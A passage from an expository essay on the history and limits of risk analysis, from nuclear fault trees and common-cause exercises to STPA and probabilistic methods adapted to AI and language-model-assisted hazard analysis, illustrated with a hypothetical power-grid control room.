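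*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second exercise, which asked ten teams to identify, model and quantify dependent failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. These estimates depend heavily on judgement. In the illustrative control room, one analyst might choose a beta factor of 0.01 for the two forecasting models and another might choose 0.1. With the same tree and the same failure probability for each model, the second analyst's figure for both models failing together is more than five times the first's.

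Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, according to Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988). Their estimates varied widely, even between teams that used the same method. In the control room, every cut set includes the operator's failure to notice, so if two teams' estimates of the probability of that failure differ tenfold, their estimates for load shedding will too.

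*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a later exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store at a chemical plant. According to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, the teams had the same input data and boundary conditions, and the organisers compared their results phase by phase to find where they diverged. Despite the shared data and conditions, estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude.

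These exercises measure how much a result depends on who produced it. Close agreement would not have proved the teams right, since they could all have left out the same cause. Such exercises are rare. Van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues (2024) describe a comparison of nuclear accident consequences by six institutions as the first large international one in 30 years. No equivalent seems to exist for an AI-dependent system, although one could be fairly cheap. Ten teams could analyse the same control room, using the same test records for its two forecasting models, and compare their cut sets before any probabilities.

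### The reactor safety study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen's 1975 reactor safety study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its executive summary estimated that 100 reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more, about the same as meteorites. The summary estimated that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

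A group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reported in September 1978. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. One of their targets was its treatment of common causes. When Rasmussen's team did not know how strongly two failures were linked, it took the geometric mean of two extremes. For two components that each fail 1 time in 100, the extremes are 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always fail together, so the method gives

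√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001.

This is close to the result for a beta factor of 0.1, a plausible value. But the square root is only a compromise between two assumptions and is not based on failure records.

Lewis's group also held that no fault tree or event tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, but that analysts can give good reasons to believe that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. The group nevertheless approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more. The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error were important sources of risk, and the group complained that regulators and researchers had not changed their priorities to match.

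Six months later, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island led to a small leak through a stuck relief valve, and the operators misread the leak. Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors from other manufacturers, so it had no estimate for this plant, but it had drawn attention to this kind of accident.

### Predictions and the accident record

By the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.725. Five large reactors had melted down in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of three or more was about 4%. Some analysts also count smaller accidents in which only part of the fuel melted, which makes the prediction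 look worse.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen's team, who had studied American designs. American plants have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year. That range includes the 1975 estimate, but also a rate more than 20 times as high.

Near misses provide more data. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka of Oak Ridge National Laboratory used incidents from 1969 to 1979 to estimate the frequency of severe core damage, and got 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Even the lower figure is 34 times Rasmussen's. The nuclear industry disputed their calculation and arrived at a much lower number. Using near misses is difficult partly because an analyst has to estimate how close each incident came to disaster, which takes the same kind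 of judgement as the original study.

Fukushima is also a clear case of an event missing from the analysis. The tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for, and it flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once. Many risk studies at the time mainly covered faults inside the plant, and better failure data for pumps and valves would not have revealed the danger of such a flood.

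Defenders of these studies reply that the overall accident frequency is their least useful result. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served on the Commission, argued in 2004 that the numbers should be only one input to decisions, and that the studies had uncovered failure paths that the traditional design rules missed. Three Mile Island supports that view. But rankings of weak points depend on the same uncertain data as the total. In the control room, changing the weather feed's failure probability by a factor of 100, the spread that the IAEA found, reordered the ranking. The list of cut sets is more reliable because it needs no probabilities, but it still depends on how well the analyst knows the system.

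### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people will never know enough about some systems to foresee every accident. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see, for example because one part serves several functions or because unrelated parts sit close together. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Adding safety devices may not help, because they introduce new interactions.

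Machine learning can tighten the coupling even when it works well. A grid operator with a more accurate forecast has good reason to keep less capacity in reserve. A forecast error that the larger reserve would have covered can then leave customers without power.

Other researchers, notably the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that some organisations run dangerous, complex operations for years with very few accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and the authority of junior staff to stop an operation. Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, is also open to challenge. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators misread the situation in a similar way.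 The interaction was therefore foreseeable by 1979, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

Perrow's theory also gives no accident rate. An accident that is bound to happen eventually might happen next year or in 10,000 years, and the right policy depends on which. His argument is a better reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities than to abandon the calculation.

### Accidents in which every component works

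Nancy Leveson, who had tested N-version programming with John Knight, objects that a fault tree breaks an accident down into failures, but an accident can happen when every component does what its specification requires. Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and that the software treated this signal as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

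The data centres that left the American grid in 2024 also fit this description, and so might the robotaxi queue in San Francisco.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it, and an accident occurs when the commands are wrong for the situation. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, set out in the *STPA Handbook* that she and John Thomas published in 2018:

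1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out the causal scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command, or to a safe command having no effect.

### An automated dispatcher

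Suppose an automated dispatcher takes over the operator's routine work in the example control room. Every half hour, the dispatcher receives a new demand forecast from a learned model and decides which power stations to start or stop. A human supervisor can overrule the dispatcher.

The loss is that customers lose supply, and the hazard is that available generation falls below demand. In the control structure, the supervisor is above the dispatcher and the dispatcher is above the stations. The stations report their status to the dispatcher, while meters on the grid supply the forecasting model. The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe, shown here for the command to start a reserve station:

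| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The dispatcher does not start the station although demand is about to exceed supply |
| Given when it causes harm | It starts a station whose only line is already full |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts the station too late for the evening peak |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It shuts the station down before the peak is over |

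In the fourth step, the analyst asks how the dispatcher could start the station too late. Suppose the station needs 45 minutes to start and demand begins to rise above the forecast just after 5:00 p.m. The next forecast arrives at 5:30, the dispatcher responds at once, and the station delivers power at 6:15. If demand peaks at 6:00, the power comes 15 minutes too late, even though the forecasting model, the dispatcher and the station have all met their specifications.

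The longest possible delay is 30 + 45 = 75 minutes, so the control room needs enough fast-starting reserve to cover any error that could develop in that time. Designers can check whether it has enough. If demand could rise 1 GW above the forecast in 75 minutes, the control room needs at least 1 GW from a source such as batteries. Updating the forecast every five minutes would cut the longest delay to 50 minutes.

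Other scenarios involve wrong beliefs. The station might report "ready" when it accepts the command instead of when it produces power. The supervisor might see that the dispatcher has sent the command and assume that the problem is solved. Two neighbouring control rooms, each with its own dispatcher, might both have the same reserve station in their plans. Better forecasts would not help in any of these cases.

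An analyst could include any of these in a fault tree once someone had thought of them, and the command faults of Vesely and colleagues already cover some. STPA's advantage is that it prompts the analyst to ask about commands, timing and beliefs, which an analyst searching for faulty parts may never consider.

STPA has limits too. It gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether to spend more money on preventing the late start or the misleading status report. The number of cases can also grow quickly. A dispatcher with 20 commands has 80 combinations of command and type to examine, and if ten yes-or-no conditions affect whether a command is safe, there are 81,920. STPA also doesn't guarantee completeness, because a control structure can leave out a link just as a fault tree can.

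### How STPA compares with older methods

According to Leveson, the Electric Power Research Institute tried several methods, including fault trees, on a control system design for a nuclear plant, and only STPA found the scenario behind an incident that had occurred. This is a good kind of test because the results could be checked against a real incident that the analysts didn't know about. But it covered only one incident, and Leveson, who reported the result, invented STPA.

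In 2017 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues published a more even result from comparing STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects forward. Both methods found most types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. This suggests using both on a system such as the control room, which contains ordinary equipment as well as learned models.

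Researchers have since applied STPA to AI systems. Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, used it on a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside the company that built it. He found causal factors that a less structured analysis might miss and recommended STPA as a check on other safety methods. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose using STPA to find hazards in how an agent uses software tools, then turning the results into rules that a program can enforce. For the dispatcher, one such rule might forbid stopping a station while the forecast is more than 30 minutes old. Neither paper measures how many accidents the method would prevent.

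### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from two objections to fault trees. The first is that a neural network has no separate parts whose failure rates an analyst can combine, as a power network does with its generators, lines and transformers. The second is that an advanced AI system may fail in ways the tree doesn't include, because it can discover new ways of reaching its objective.

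Their replacement has three main elements. The first is a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. An assessor works through these aspects one by one instead of starting from well-known dangers, and asks what could go wrong both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. The second is risk pathways, which the assessor traces forward from an aspect of the system to a harm and backward from a harm to the system. The third is a set of broad bands for likelihood and severity, with a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

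Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the suggested likelihood formula as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

Bands reflect the uncertainty here better than single figures, but multiplying them widens the range quickly. If an assessor knows each of the three factors only to within a band whose top is ten times its bottom, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. If the three errors are independent and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the product's distribution still covers a factor of 46. An estimate that wide may be enough to decide which of two dangers to study first, but it can't show that a system meets a strict safety limit.

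Murray and colleagues aim for more detailed figures in six steps. They choose representative scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurable indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how AI changes the model's parameters and combine the results by simulation. They have tested this mostly on cyber attacks, where the expected loss is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage.

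Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each attack power companies four times a year. An attack needs three steps, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a successful one costs $5 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of completing the third step, the loss rises to $40 million. If easier attacks also attract 50 more groups, it rises to $80 million.

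Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. They acknowledge that the predictions are hard to test because so little harm has yet been linked directly to AI. Applying the method to many cyber scenarios shows that analysts can use it, but not that its estimates are right.

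### The open questions, and what carries over

Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 workshop report sorts the unsolved problems of such work into five groups: the structure of risk models, their scope and level of detail, the use of evidence and expert opinion, checking and updating the models, and deciding who should build and oversee them. The report does not try to solve these problems, but it separates those that need more data from those that reflect disagreement about concepts or a lack of institutions. This distinction is useful because more data will not settle the last two kinds.

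It also compares scenario-based estimates like those of Murray and colleagues with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Analysts can update a Bayesian network as evidence arrives, but large networks are slow to solve, and experts struggle to supply accurate figures for them.

Bayesian networks carry over to power systems particularly well. In an illustrative version of the control room, heatwaves occur on 1% of evenings. The reserve is short on 50% of those evenings and 1.5% of others, and the forecast is too low on 50% of those and 0.5% of others. Overall, the forecast is too low on about 1% of evenings. But when staff learn that the reserve is short, the probability of a heatwave rises to 25%, and so

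P(forecast too low, given a short reserve) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.005 ≈ 0.13.

The second fault is thirteen times as likely as usual, although neither fault causes the other.

In transport, it helps to trace pathways in both directions, because working backward from a broad harm, such as many stranded robotaxis, reveals causes other than a power cut. In finance, running firms' trading models on the same scenarios could link a measured indicator to a model parameter. The rest of the method fits a market crash less well, because Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time.

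The cyber-attack formula can supply the frequency of an initiating event in any of the three sectors, but its damage figure needs care because an attack on a grid already short of reserve may do far more damage than the same attack on an ordinary day.

The claim that an AI system may invent new ways to fail applies mainly to general-purpose agents. A demand forecaster that only returns a number has four possible errors: the number can be too high, too low, late or missing. If the control room replaced its automated dispatcher with a general-purpose agent that could write its own programs and contact suppliers, the list of possible actions would have no obvious end, and the broader taxonomy would be worth the effort.

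### Language models as analysts

Language models can read more documents than a team of engineers and might notice events that the team would miss. To do this, they would need to understand fault trees, build them correctly and think of causes that are not in the documents.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, test the first of these. Their benchmark has 126 fault trees from 24 fields, with an average of 140 nodes each, and 3,130 test cases. A language model receives a tree as text and questions a simulated user, who answers vaguely and later corrects an earlier statement. To pass, the model must find every underlying fault within a limited number of turns. The main comparison used a sample of 372 cases:

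| Model | All cases | One or two faults | Five or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

The top two models are three cases apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For most of the models, the most common error was poor planning, such as asking again about a fault the user had already described. Misreading the tree was less common. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The benchmark also provides little evidence about completeness, because the model receives a finished tree and only has to search it.

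In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) had a language model build a model of the emergency coolant injection system at Millstone 1, a closed American reactor, from documents. Instead of a fault tree, they used a functional model, which starts from what the system must achieve and works down to the components that achieve it. They argue that this covers unexpected faults better because the analyst does not have to list the faults in advance.

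In five runs, the program found every goal, function and subfunction in the experts' reference model and missed about one to three components per run. It did worse on the logic gates connecting components to subfunctions, getting between 1 in 27 and 1 in 9 wrong. The whole model scored an average of 90 out of 100 when the program handled one item at a time and 86 when it handled fifteen together.

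A wrong gate can matter more than a missing component. In the control room's fault tree, the forecasts are misleading if the weather feed is corrupt or if both models fail. Changing that OR gate to an AND gate would make the estimated probability of load shedding about 11,000 times too low. An engineer should check every gate in a generated model, even if the model's overall score is high.

Experts supplied the reference model in this test, so a perfect score would mean that the program had matched them, not that either had found everything. Marandi and colleagues treat common-cause failures only partly. The program warns of a possible shared cause when identical components appear on alternative paths, but it does not model the cause. It might not give this warning for two forecasting models that have different names but the same training data.

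Researchers have also tried using language models for STPA. In 2023 Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyse a car's emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged it inadequate without human involvement but thought it could outperform human experts with careful guidance. If a model suggests ten hazards and three are new and real, it is useful even if an engineer has to reject the other seven.

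The risk is that staff will treat the model's list as complete, or as an independent check on another model's list. An analyst can estimate how many hazards two lists have missed by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m on both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

In an invented example, a system has 100 hazards, of which only 50 appear in any document. Two language models each list 40 of the documented hazards and none of the others, and 32 hazards are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Together the lists contain 48 hazards, so the analyst concludes that two are missing, when the true number is 52. Suppose instead that the second list comes from an experienced operator, who also lists 40 hazards, only 25 of them documented. If 20 hazards are on both lists, the estimate rises to 80, still too low but much closer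 to the true total.

The blind spots may be worse when the system under analysis also contains a language model. If the analyst and the dispatcher are versions of one base model, both may misinterpret the same instruction, and the analyst will then not detect the dispatcher's error. Most of the programs that language models wrote to check Rovai's satellite catalogue software repeated its error. *JFTA-Bench* has a milder form of this problem. Language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted all but three of its trees. Human experts reviewed the drafts, but they may not have added every cause that the models left out.

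One way to test a language model as an analyst is to give it a real system's documents from before an accident that is not in its training data, and ask it to list the hazards. For the FAA's failure of November 2026, the documents would be the network plans, the router specifications and the record of the failed installation in October. An engineer could then check whether the list includes a new router flooding the backup line, and count the false alarms.
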